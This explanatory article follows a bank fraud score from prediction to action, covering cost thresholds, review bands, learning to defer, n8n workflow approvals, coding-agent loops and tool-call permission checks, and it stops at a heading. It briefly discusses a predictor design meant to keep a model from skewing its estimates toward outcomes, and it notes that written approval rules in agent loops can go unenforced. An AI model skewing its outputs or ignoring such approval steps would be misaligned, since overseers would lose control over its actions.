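# From Machine-Learning Output to Real-World Action: Automation Interfaces and Human Intervention

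## What connects a model's output to an action?

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in data about a case and returns an estimate, such as a probability, a category or a piece of text. Its developers fit it to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand, a method called machine learning. The estimate affects nobody until another program or a person acts on it. Fraud control in banking is a useful example because banks score very large numbers of payments and must act on the scores within seconds.

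### One payment, five links

Suppose a customer tries to buy a €400 camera from an online shop late in the evening. Her click starts a chain of five links: the input, the prediction, the decision rule, the action interface and the effect on her.

The input is the bank system's data on the payment: the amount, time, shop and card. The system also computes quantities from past activity. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gives the example of the number of transactions on a card in the last hour. The card network Visa (2019) said its own service examines more than 500 risk attributes per transaction in about a millisecond.

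A prediction is any model output before anyone or anything has acted on it. In the systems that Aparício and colleagues describe, it is a score between 0 and 1, typically the probability that the payment is fraudulent given the input. If the model returns 0.08 for the camera purchase, it estimates an 8% chance of fraud. That score doesn't specify what the bank should do, and it would be the same even if the bank planned to ignore it.

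A decision rule connects a model's prediction to an action, for example "block the payment if the score exceeds 0.05". The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Real systems have many rules, sometimes hundreds. Some use the score, while others use the input directly, such as a rule that declines any payment above a certain amount. Two rules can call for opposite actions on the same payment. Aparício and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to give every rule a priority. The highest-priority active rule that applies to the payment then determines whether the system accepts it, declines it or sends it to an analyst. Staff can switch rules on and off at any time without changing the model.

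The action interface is the software or hardware that carries out the chosen action. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue their own cards, and its guide *Issuing real-time authorizations* documents one such interface. When somebody uses a card, Stripe sends a request to the issuing business's server, which replies with an "approved" field set to true or false. If the business runs a fraud model, the model's score affects the payment through this field.

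The customer's purchase fails. She may try again with another card, or she may go without the camera. Visa cited a study in which 51% of cardholders hit by a wrongful decline used another card to complete the purchase at the same shop. At an 8% probability of fraud, her payment was probably legitimate, so the block most likely turned away an honest customer. That mistake would not be evidence against the prediction, because the 8% estimate may have been exactly right.

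### The same score with different wiring

The bank can change every step that follows the model's output of 0.08 without changing the model or the output. The table shows what then happens to the camera payment.

| Where the score goes | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| A monthly report that nobody reads | It goes through, as it would with no model at all |
| An alert to an analyst, with the payment on hold until the analyst answers | It goes through only if the analyst approves it |
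| An alert to an analyst, with the payment on hold for a limited time | It goes through unless the analyst refuses it in time |
| An automatic block above 0.05 | It fails at once |
| An automatic block above 0.05, with a text message to the customer | It fails, then goes through on a second attempt if she confirms it |

The last row is a product that Stripe sells. According to Stripe's *Radar*, its guide to fraud tools for card issuers, a cardholder who confirms by text within 60 minutes can retry the payment, and her card will have no fraud-related declines at that shop for the next seven days. A bank can use different rows for different payments. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes businesses that accept payments with low scores, send those with medium scores to human reviewers or ask for extra verification, and block those with the highest scores.

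Vendors already treat the score and its use as separate products. Visa's *Risk Essentials* page offers the risk score as one product and the tools for acting on it as another: a rule editor, a queue for cases needing review, and reports. In 2019, more than 8,000 financial institutions in 129 countries used Visa's scoring service, and each cardholder's institution made its own decision to approve, decline or follow up. One bank could therefore decline a payment that another would approve at the same score. Stripe suggests three starting points to its customers: block scores above 75 to approve as many payments as possible, above 50 for a balance, or above 25 to keep risk as low as possible. A payment with a score of 60 would be allowed only at the 75 threshold.

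Sometimes a system acts without using the model's prediction. If a business's server takes longer than two seconds to answer, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to a default that the business chose in advance. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* guide, if the business has never connected a server for these requests, Stripe approves the payment without sending the request, so even an excellent fraud model would make no difference at this point. A payment may also appear in the log as approved when the server returned an error, so Stripe tells businesses to check the recorded reason as well.

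Staffing also affects whether a model's output leads to action. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) notes that when specialists lack the capacity to resolve an alert, the bank drops it or sometimes moves it to a backlog, so the alert has little more effect than an unread report. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar problem in Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix transfers are final within seconds, and in 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims, so a bank has to stop a fraud before the money moves. It may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the transfer settles by default. In one set of simulated runs, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst had dealt with them. Matching the analysts' shifts to the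 hours when alerts arrive cut that to 2% with the same decision rule and total working hours, so the improvement did not come from better predictions. The simulation was calibrated to central bank data, but a real bank's figures would differ.

Some changes to how a model's output is connected to an action matter less. At two real clients, many of the rules in the existing systems were redundant. Aparício and colleagues matched those systems' performance with about half of the rules at one client and about a fifth at the other.

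### Automated predictors, systems trained to act, and people

An automated predictor is a model trained only to predict, whose outputs cause actions through a decision rule and an action interface. One example is a bank's fraud model whose score triggers an automatic block. The bank trained the model on past payments labeled "fraudulent" or "legitimate" and, during training, never rewarded it for the result of blocking a payment.

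A system trained to act is rewarded during training for the results of its own actions, as in reinforcement learning. In the payment example, it would try blocking and approving payments, and its training would favor the choices that saved the most money. A bank can use this kind of system alongside a model trained only to predict. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* applies a reinforcement-learning method to the choice of alert threshold, while an ordinary fraud model supplies the score. The customer with the camera could not tell from a declined payment which kind of system was involved.

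People can take two main positions in the process. A human in the loop must contribute before the action can take effect, like the analyst who has to approve the camera payment. A human on the loop can stop or change an action that would otherwise go ahead, like the analyst who has 30 minutes to refuse a Pix transfer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An analyst is in the loop if the payment would wait in their absence, and on the loop if it would settle anyway. The screen, the score and the buttons can be identical in both cases.

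These terms describe a person's position in the process, not how well the person fills it. An analyst who approves every payment without looking is still in the loop, because Baum and Laux count even a routine sign-off as a gate if the process cannot continue without it. They add that the person needs capacity, information and authority for the position to be effective.

The everyday meaning of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the whole vocabulary, points out that keeping a friend "in the loop" means keeping the friend informed, whereas a person in an engineer's control loop has some influence on what happens. An analyst who receives a copy of every block notice but cannot reverse a block is in the loop only in the everyday sense, and is in neither position under the definitions used here.

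### What "the model has no agency" leaves open

People often reassure one another that a predictive model has no agency, which is a fair description of the model itself. The fraud model only computes a number, 0.08. It holds no payment orders and has no connection to the card network.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites the classical AI definition of an agent as anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it. The fraud model cannot intervene on its own, but the bank's complete system meets the definition because it receives payments and refuses some of them. It would still meet the definition if the model were crude. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines the category broadly, counting rule-based automation, chess engines and self-driving cars among the systems that have an agentic loop.

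As *Inference after coding agents* also notes, people now often use "agent" in a narrower sense, to mean a system whose model chooses its own steps and their sequence. The bank's system doesn't meet this definition because its programmers fixed the steps in advance, but it still blocks the camera payment. Under either definition, one can learn what the system can do by examining its decision rules and its action interface's permissions.

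*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a very capable predictor without agency. The model would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, and its training would never use the downstream effects of its predictions as a reward. Any agency an application needs would come from separate, inspectable software around the model. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the design with a software update that follows the same chain as the bank's payment. The surrounding program proposes to install a patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a deployment layer compares those estimates with preset safety thresholds before it permits the installation.

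If the design works, it removes the worry that a model, such as one that scores transactions for fraud at a bank, might skew its estimates to bring about some outcome. But Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and their argument covers neither the safety of such systems nor deliberate misuse. A bank could still use unskewed fraud scores in a bad rule for deciding what action to take.

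### When the prediction is text

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fits the same description, although its output looks less like a prediction. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines the model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. The model "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". In a chatbot, a surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Another loop alternates the replies with the user's messages.

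Suppose the customer gets her camera, finds that the shop has charged her twice, and complains to the bank's chatbot. The model's reply may include a line of structured text that names a refund function and an amount of €400. This is a tool call, and OpenAI's *Function calling* guide lists refunds among the things developers might connect a model to. The tool call doesn't move any money by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* page states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The bank's own software has to read the line and run the refund. If a programmer deletes the code that does this, the same line stays in a log and no refund is made.

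Developers call the surrounding program a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists an action interface among its six components, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agency arises from the model together with its environment and is "not located in the model alone." The fraud model and the language model differ here mainly in how much they leave to the decision rule. The bank's rule has to supply the action for a score of 0.08, whereas the refund text already specifies the action and the amount, so the bank's software may do little more than run it or refuse.

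It would be a mistake to call a language model "just" a predictor of text, and Shanahan wrote his note partly to disown that reading of his earlier work. Many language models have also had further training since they learned to predict text. Anthropic says it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain tools, in the exact format those tools use. Other software still has to execute what Claude writes, but a model trained this way is closer to a system trained to act than the bank's fraud model is.

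## How is a score turned into a decision?

The bank in the camera example blocked every payment with a fraud score above 0.05. That threshold follows from the costs of the bank's two possible mistakes, blocking a legitimate payment and allowing a fraudulent one.

### Two costs and a threshold

The bank can block a legitimate payment, which is a false positive, or let a fraudulent one through, which is a false negative. Call the costs of these mistakes C_FP and C_FN, and let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Blocking is a mistake only if the payment is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

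(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the bank should block when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrong block costs the bank €10 in support calls and lost business, and a missed fraud costs it €190 on average. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 190) = 0.05. The camera purchase scored 0.08. Among 100 payments with that score, about 92 are honest and 8 are fraudulent. Blocking them all costs €920 and allowing them all costs €1,520, so the bank should block them even though it will be wrong 92 times. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the formula and also concludes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of €1 and €19 would give the same threshold.

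The cost of a mistake differs between payments, which an average doesn't show. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment loses $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The cost of a mistake is the difference in dollars between the outcomes of the right and wrong actions on the same payment, which is 20 + 0.02x for wrongly refusing and x + 20 for wrongly approving. The threshold for refusal is then about 0.23 for a $50 payment, 0.06 for a $400 payment and 0.02 for a $5,000 payment. At a score of 0.08, the bank would approve the first and refuse the other two.

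### When 8% does not mean 8%

The derivation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that p matches how often fraud really occurs. For example, about 20% of the payments that a calibrated model scores at 0.20 are fraudulent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that its own version of the threshold formula is valid only if p is calibrated.

Suppose the bank's model gives a score of 0.08 to 10,000 payments, but only 200 of them, or 2%, are fraudulent. Blocking them all costs 9,800 × €10 = €98,000, whereas allowing them would have cost 200 × €190 = €38,000. The bank's rule is correct, but because the scores are too high, the bank loses €60,000 more than if it had allowed the payments. Scores that are too low also cost money. If 10,000 payments score 0.03 but 10% of them are fraudulent, the bank allows them at a cost of €190,000, when blocking them would have cost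 €90,000.

Some errors in a score don't change the decision. A payment with a score of 0.30 and a true probability of 0.15 gets blocked either way, because both are above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the general point that applying a threshold rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on.

Training data is a common source of wrong probabilities. Fraud is rare, so developers often train on data with a larger share of fraud than real traffic has. Elkan gives a correction for this. If half of the training payments were fraudulent but only 1% of payments in real traffic are, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.039, and the bank should let the payment through. Elkan also notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities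 too close to 0 or 1. For these models, he recommends finding a threshold by experiment.

The bank can also recalibrate, which means replacing each score with the frequency of fraud it has observed at that score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that anyone who wants the best payoff can safely act on a calibrated prediction as if it were the true probability, whatever their costs. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that recalibrating and then applying the cost threshold is the best rule among those that use only the score.

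A calibrated score can still be the same for cases with very different true probabilities. Suppose half of the payments scored at 0.08 have a true probability of 0.01 and the other half 0.15. The score is calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.08, and the bank blocks all of these payments at an average cost of €9.20. A model that could distinguish the two halves would let the bank allow the safer half and block the other, reducing the average cost to €5.20. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* calls the source of this gap grouping loss, and adjusting the scores alone cannot remove it.

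### A fixed number of investigations

Sometimes the bank cannot act on every payment above the threshold. If five analysts can each investigate 40 payments a day, the bank can sort the day's payments by score and investigate the top 200. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes setting a cutoff either from a budget, as here, or from the costs of the two errors.

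Under the budget rule, the cutoff is the score of the 200th payment. On a quiet day that might be 0.04, and the analysts would look at the camera purchase. During a wave of fraud it might be 0.30, and they would skip it, even though the customer, the shop and the score are the same.

A ranking depends less on calibration than a threshold does. Halving every score would leave the same 200 payments at the top. But the bank can't tell from the list whether the 201st payment was worth investigating or whether it should hire another analyst, because both depend on the actual probabilities of fraud. Calibration also matters if the bank ranks by expected loss. A €5,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €500, while a €20 payment with a 30% chance has an expected loss of only €6.

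More accurate predictions don't always produce a better ranking. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner with a fixed number of grants to prevent evictions, job losses or similar outcomes. Each period the planner learns more about everyone, so the individual estimates improve, but the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to identify, are also the most likely to suffer the outcome and leave the pool. Those who remain are more alike and harder to rank, so the ranking can get worse on average. The effect is stronger when risks in the population are very unequal, and it can justify acting early on rough predictions. This is a mathematical result about a simplified population, but the same problem could arise wherever the clearest cases disappear before anyone acts.

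### Three bands: allow, review, block

So far the bank has chosen only between allowing and blocking. Now suppose it can also send a payment to an analyst, at a cost of €2 per case. The analyst catches a share d of the fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones. The expected costs of the three options are

Allow: 190p

Block: 10(1 − p)

Review: 2 + 190(1 − d)p + 10f(1 − p)

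For a perfect reviewer, d = 1 and f = 0, so a review always costs €2. Review is cheaper than allowing the payment when 190p > 2, or p > 0.011, and cheaper than blocking it when 10(1 − p) > 2, or p < 0.80. The bank should therefore replace the single threshold of 0.05 with two, allowing payments below 0.011, blocking those above 0.80 and sending everything between to the analyst.

Suppose the analyst makes mistakes, catching 90% of fraud and wrongly blocking 2% of good payments. A review then costs 2 + 19p + 0.2(1 − p), or 2.2 + 18.8p. Review is cheaper than allowing the payment when 171.2p > 2.2, or p > 0.013, and cheaper than blocking it when 7.8 > 28.8p, or p < 0.27. The lower limit has barely moved, but the upper one has fallen from 0.80 to 0.27. At high scores most payments are fraudulent, so an analyst who releases a tenth of the fraud costs more than an automatic block.

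The final example is a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of fraud and wrongly blocks 3% of good payments. The 13.6% comes from an experiment, reported by the programmer Simon Willison, in which that share of paid testers refused a dangerous command. The 3% is an assumption. A review now costs 2.3 + 163.86p, which is cheaper than allowing the payment only when p > 0.088 and cheaper than blocking it only when p < 0.044. No value of p satisfies both conditions, so the bank should never use this reviewer.

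| Fraud probability | Allow | Block | Perfect reviewer | Catches 90% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | €0.95 | €9.95 | €2.00 | €2.29 | €3.12 |
| 0.03 | €5.70 | €9.70 | €2.00 | €2.76 | €7.22 |
| 0.05 | €9.50 | €9.50 | €2.00 | €3.14 | €10.49 |
| 0.08 | €15.20 | €9.20 | €2.00 | €3.70 | €15.41 |
| 0.50 | €95.00 | €5.00 | €2.00 | €11.60 | €84.23 |
| 0.90 | €171.00 | €1.00 | €2.00 | €19.12 | €149.77 |

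A reviewer is worth using only if a review costs less than the most it can save. A review saves the most at p = 0.05, where allowing and blocking both cost €9.50. The reviewer's mistakes there cost 9.5(1 − d) + 9.5f, so a review saves 9.5(d − f) before the bank pays for it. The saving is €8.36 for the reviewer who catches 90% and about €1.01 for the one who catches 13.6%. The weaker reviewer would therefore be worth using only if a review cost less than about €1.01, and then only in a narrow band of p around 0.05.

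These bands apply if the analyst's error rates are the same at every score. If the analyst is better at spotting obvious fraud than subtle fraud, the limits shift, and the bank needs the error rates for each range of scores to calculate the new limits.

### The reject option and learning to defer

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a classifier should withhold its decision, or reject a case. This is now known as Chow's rule. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. The chance that the classifier's best guess is wrong is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, and the classifier should reject the case when that chance exceeds c. With two classes, it should reject when the probability p of one class lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when p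 is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

The same reasoning with unequal costs gives the perfect reviewer's band, whose limits are 2/190 and 1 − 2/10. Rejection is pointless if it costs too much. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) requires the cost of rejection to lie between those of a correct and a wrong prediction. In the payment example, the ceiling on that cost is €9.50, which is lower than the cost of either mistake. The calibration problem also affects Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class.

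Chow's constant c doesn't account for what happens after a rejection. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) object that somebody usually has to decide the rejected case, and that this person is better at some cases than others. Suppose a model is unsure about a rare melanoma that lacks pigment, so a reject rule passes these cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues call their alternative learning to defer, and prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

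Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss for the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

In this formula, x is the input, y is the true answer and m is the expert's answer. The classifier h gives the automatic answer, and the rejector r chooses who decides, where 0 means the classifier and 1 means the expert. Each expression in curly brackets equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two losses applies to each case. E is the average over all cases. For the bank, ℓ is €190 for a missed fraud and €10 for a wrong block. The analyst's mistakes cost the same amounts, and ℓ_exp adds €2 for each review. If the system knows only the score and the analyst's overall error rates, minimizing the average loss gives exactly the three bands above.

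A rule that also uses the expert's chance of being right on each case can do better than one based on the score alone. Mozannar and Sontag show that, when all mistakes count equally and review carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the classifier's best guess. Two payments with the same score can then be handled differently, for example because the analyst knows electronics shops well but airlines badly.

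This loss is hard to minimize directly because the 0-or-1 choices give the usual training methods no gradual slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more label, so the model gives it a probability alongside "fraudulent" and "legitimate". Training rewards the model for putting probability on the correct label and, whenever the expert was right, on "defer" as well. They prove that the ideal solution to this easier problem makes the same decisions as the ideal solution to the original one. The method needs examples of the expert's past decisions.

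Researchers disagree about whether to train the classifier and the rejector together. Mozannar and Sontag favor joint training because a model with limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, reply that such a model will be weak on the cases it usually hands over, which it has to decide itself if the analysts are off sick. This is a serious objection for a bank with changing shifts, and Alves and colleagues train the two parts separately.

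### Reviewers who are busy, tired or unevenly skilled

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at Feedzai, also added limits on each analyst's workload. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then assigns a whole batch at once so that nobody exceeds their quota. They tested it on synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In their main scenario, a wrong rejection cost 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, close to the 10-to-190 ratio above. Across all scenarios, the method cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The saving with a real team is unknown. They simulated the analysts because few large datasets include several people's decisions on the same cases.

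Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when one of two decision-makers can take only a fixed share of cases, it should get those where its advantage over the other is largest. The "top 200" rule is therefore not always best. For the analyst who catches 90% of fraud, if payments that nobody reviews go through, the gain from review is 171.2p − 2.2, which grows with p, so the analyst should start with the highest scores. If the bank can also block payments automatically, the gain peaks at p = 0.05 and is negative above p = 0.27, so the analyst should review payments around the threshold and leave the highest scores to the automatic block.

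Review also takes time, and each new case delays the ones behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that for a fraud unit with a fixed staff, the real cost of a review is this delay, which grows with the backlog, rather than a fixed amount per case. If delay adds €3 to the €2 review, the band for the 90% reviewer shrinks from 0.013–0.27 to 0.030–0.17. In their model, the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the queue grows and more when the predictor becomes less reliable. Both can happen at once, since a failing model creates more work for the same staff. If incoming work and unreliability are together too high, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly.

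The deferral rule also determines what the bank can learn. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions or passes them to experts, where only the passed cases ever get a verified answer. If the model looks reliable at some confidence level because of a few lucky early results, the system stops deferring those cases and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it defers more at first, while still taking the queue into account. The paper proves that the algorithm's shortfall compared with a system that knew the accuracies from the start is close to the minimum possible. However, it assumes that experts are always right, so it leaves out the human error that shrank the bands above.

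A person's skill can also change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up and then tire. In one simulated curve, accuracy climbs from 80% to 95% and then declines toward 50%. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a deferral policy that chooses between the model and the person, taking into account how many cases the person has already handled. The policy outperformed earlier methods that assumed constant skill, but the researchers had written the fatigue curves themselves. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests deferral to simulated experts who come and go and whose specialties drift from one subject to another.

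### Who sets the costs

The labels used to train the bank's model don't indicate how bad it is to turn away an honest customer. Someone at the bank supplied the 10 and the 190, or chose 0.05 directly, which implies their ratio. Anyone who knows the threshold t can calculate that ratio as C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t. At a threshold of 0.05, one missed fraud counts as much as 19 wrong blocks.

A bank that never discusses costs still decides how to weigh its two kinds of mistake when it uses a threshold. In the widely used software library scikit-learn, a two-class model that outputs probabilities uses a threshold of 0.5 by default, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes this default as "most likely not optimal" and gives a credit example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting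 a good one. With those costs, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting exceeds one in six. Alves and colleagues had no stated costs, so they derived their cost ratio of 0.057 from a chosen target of wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate applicants.

The choice is harder to defend when the costs are not mainly financial. Elkan notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. In the United States, many courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Liu and colleagues, a table for turning scores from one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, into recommendations circulates widely, but it is unclear how its thresholds were set. Whoever set them had to weigh jailing someone who would have returned to court against releasing someone who would not. Liu and colleagues also raise the separate question of whether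 the people at highest risk are those whom an intervention would help most.

The bank's €10 covers only its own cost from a wrong block and leaves out harm to the customer, such as embarrassment at the till or a night without a hotel room. If the bank included these harms and put the cost of a wrong block at €40, its threshold would rise to about 0.17, and the customer's camera purchase, with its score of 0.08, would go through.

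## Through what interfaces do outputs become actions?

The camera payment's score of 0.08 is above the threshold of 0.05, so the bank should block the payment, but something still has to carry out the block. Action interfaces differ in how much they leave for someone else to do after the model produces its output. The common kinds, from least to most direct, are alerts, pre-filled recommendations, workflow rules, tool calls and physical actuators such as pumps.

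### Alerts and drafts

An alert only shows the output to a person. A fraud analyst who receives one, for example, has to open the case, choose an action and start it herself.

With a pre-filled recommendation, software prepares an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a public Gmail template that works this way. Every 15 minutes, the template fetches new messages and uses a language model to sort them into categories such as high priority, inquiry or billing. It then generates a reply using a prompt written for that category. A reply to a billing message, for example, confirms the amount, due date and invoice number. The template labels the message and saves the reply as a draft, which is sent only when the mailbox owner presses "send".

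A user can accept such a draft with one click but has to read and type to correct it. The template's author could also make it answer mail automatically by changing just one step, so that it sends the message instead of saving a draft.

### Workflow rules

The Gmail template runs on n8n, an open-source platform on which people build automations by connecting boxes called nodes on a screen. One node might receive a web form, another call a language model, and another post to the chat service Slack. The connection between two nodes is a workflow rule. When the model's node finishes, the next node runs on its output. The workflow's author decides in advance which actions can follow, and the model supplies the content or a category that selects one of several branches.

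Tang and colleagues measured how often workflow authors put a person on that connection. n8n stores each workflow as a text file that lists its nodes and connections. The researchers collected public templates that used a language model, removed duplicates and workflows that did nothing, and kept 6,003 files. Their program followed the connections from each language-model node for up to six steps, looking for a node that acts on an outside service such as email, messaging or a database, and recorded the nodes in between.

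| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A path to an external action through software logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| A direct path to an external action | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No path to an external action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No language-model node that the program could trace | 372 | 6.2% |
| A path to an external action through a human approval | 167 | 2.8% |

Some workflows had no external action to approve. Of the 4,268 that had a path to one, 167 (3.9%) included a detected approval.

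The method could have missed some approvals because the program counted a node as human control only if it was a recognized approval type or contained an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". Words like "review" didn't count because they often describe the task itself. The method could also overstate human approval, since one path with an approval step put the whole workflow in the human-approval row even if its other paths had none. The "software logic" category is broad, covering both a condition that stops large refunds and a parser that only extracts data from the model's text. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had traced the paths correctly.

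The choice of data is a bigger limitation. People publish templates as tutorials, demonstrations and starting points, and a company that adapts one may add or remove an approval step. The files also don't record what happened when anyone ran the workflow. The percentages therefore describe published designs, and the proportion of real actions that go ahead without approval could be quite different.

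One of the templates with an approval step shows what a complete gate needs. A language model improves a text submitted through a form, and the workflow sends the result to a reviewer by Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text if the reviewer approves it and follows a separate branch if the reviewer rejects it. If nobody answers in time, it passes the request to a manager. The Pix transfers described earlier, by contrast, settle when the analyst runs out of time.

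### A valid invoice with the wrong amount

Software checks can stop many bad outputs, but most of these checks examine the output's form. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a workflow that records invoices. A user uploads an image of an invoice to Slack, and text-recognition software converts it to text. A language model extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due. The next step removes stray formatting from the model's answer, finds the structured data in it, and converts the amounts to a standard number format. The workflow then looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with database records, and chooses what to do next.

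Suppose an invoice is for €1,250.00 and the text recognition loses the decimal point. The model receives "125000" and extracts it unchanged. It can't detect the mistake because it doesn't receive the original image. The figure is a valid number in the right field, and the invoice isn't a duplicate, so the workflow accepts a debt of €125,000 unless the figure conflicts with an existing record.

In ambiguous cases, the workflow posts a message in Slack and waits for somebody to mark the invoice as paid, mark it as unpaid or archive it. An error that looks unambiguous never reaches that person. Catching it requires comparing the extracted amount with the invoice, and Tang and colleagues suggest having either a person or a second language model do this.

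Error handling can also miss outputs that are wrong but correctly formatted. About 30% of the 6,003 workflows contained some error-handling mechanism, and in 11% the researchers could link it to the language model's output. Most of these mechanisms were simple settings that retry a failed step, continue despite the failure or pass data along. They react when a step fails, and a step does not fail just because the model returns the wrong amount in the right format.

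### Approval in coding loops

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026), a study of coding agents, found human approval far more often. It examined the Loop Library, a public catalogue of 50 "loop specifications", which are documents that a person gives to a coding agent so that it can work through repeated rounds without a new prompt each time. A loop for improving software tests, for example, might tell the agent to write one test, run all the tests, keep the change only if nothing broke, and stop after two rounds without progress.

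Macedo read all 50 entries and found human approval in 18 of the loops (36%). Approval came mostly before actions that were destructive, affected live systems, involved money or reached outside parties. Only one loop relied mainly on a person to verify the result, while 70% relied on automatic tests or fixed rules.

The gap between 36% and 2.8% can't be read as a 13-fold difference in how careful people are when they write coding loops and n8n templates. Macedo read the entries and could recognize an approval however it was worded, while the n8n program needed explicit markers. The tasks also differ. Writing text was the most common job for a language model in the n8n templates, at 31%, whereas a coding agent may be able to delete files or change a live website. Macedo's 50 entries, from a single catalogue and coded by one person, are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

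In n8n, an approval node halts the workflow until it receives an answer or times out. A loop specification, by contrast, is text that the agent reads, and a line such as "ask before deploying" does not stop a deployment unless the surrounding software also blocks it. Some of Macedo's 36% may therefore be instructions that software does not enforce.

### A tool call, step by step

In a workflow, the author fixes the possible actions and their order. With tool calls, the model's own text names the next action. Take the customer whom the shop charged twice for her camera, and who asks the bank's chatbot for her money back:

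1. The host program, which is the bank's software around the model, sends the model the conversation and a list of available functions. Each entry describes what the function does and which arguments it takes.
2. The model emits a function name and arguments, such as `issue_refund` with the payment number P-1042 and the amount 400.
3. The host parses this output, separating the name from the arguments.
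4. The host checks the format. The function must exist, the payment number must be text, and the amount must be a number.
5. The host checks permission. The bank may allow refunds only on the customer's own payments, only up to a certain amount, or only after an employee approves.
6. The host runs the function with its own credentials, the digital keys that the payment system accepts.
7. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, which may produce a reply to the customer or another tool call.

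The model never holds the credentials, but its text can trigger any action they allow. If the bank's key can refund any payment and the permission check doesn't confirm that the payment belongs to the customer, a wrong digit in the payment number sends €400 to a stranger. The request would still pass the format check, as the invoice did.

### The Model Context Protocol

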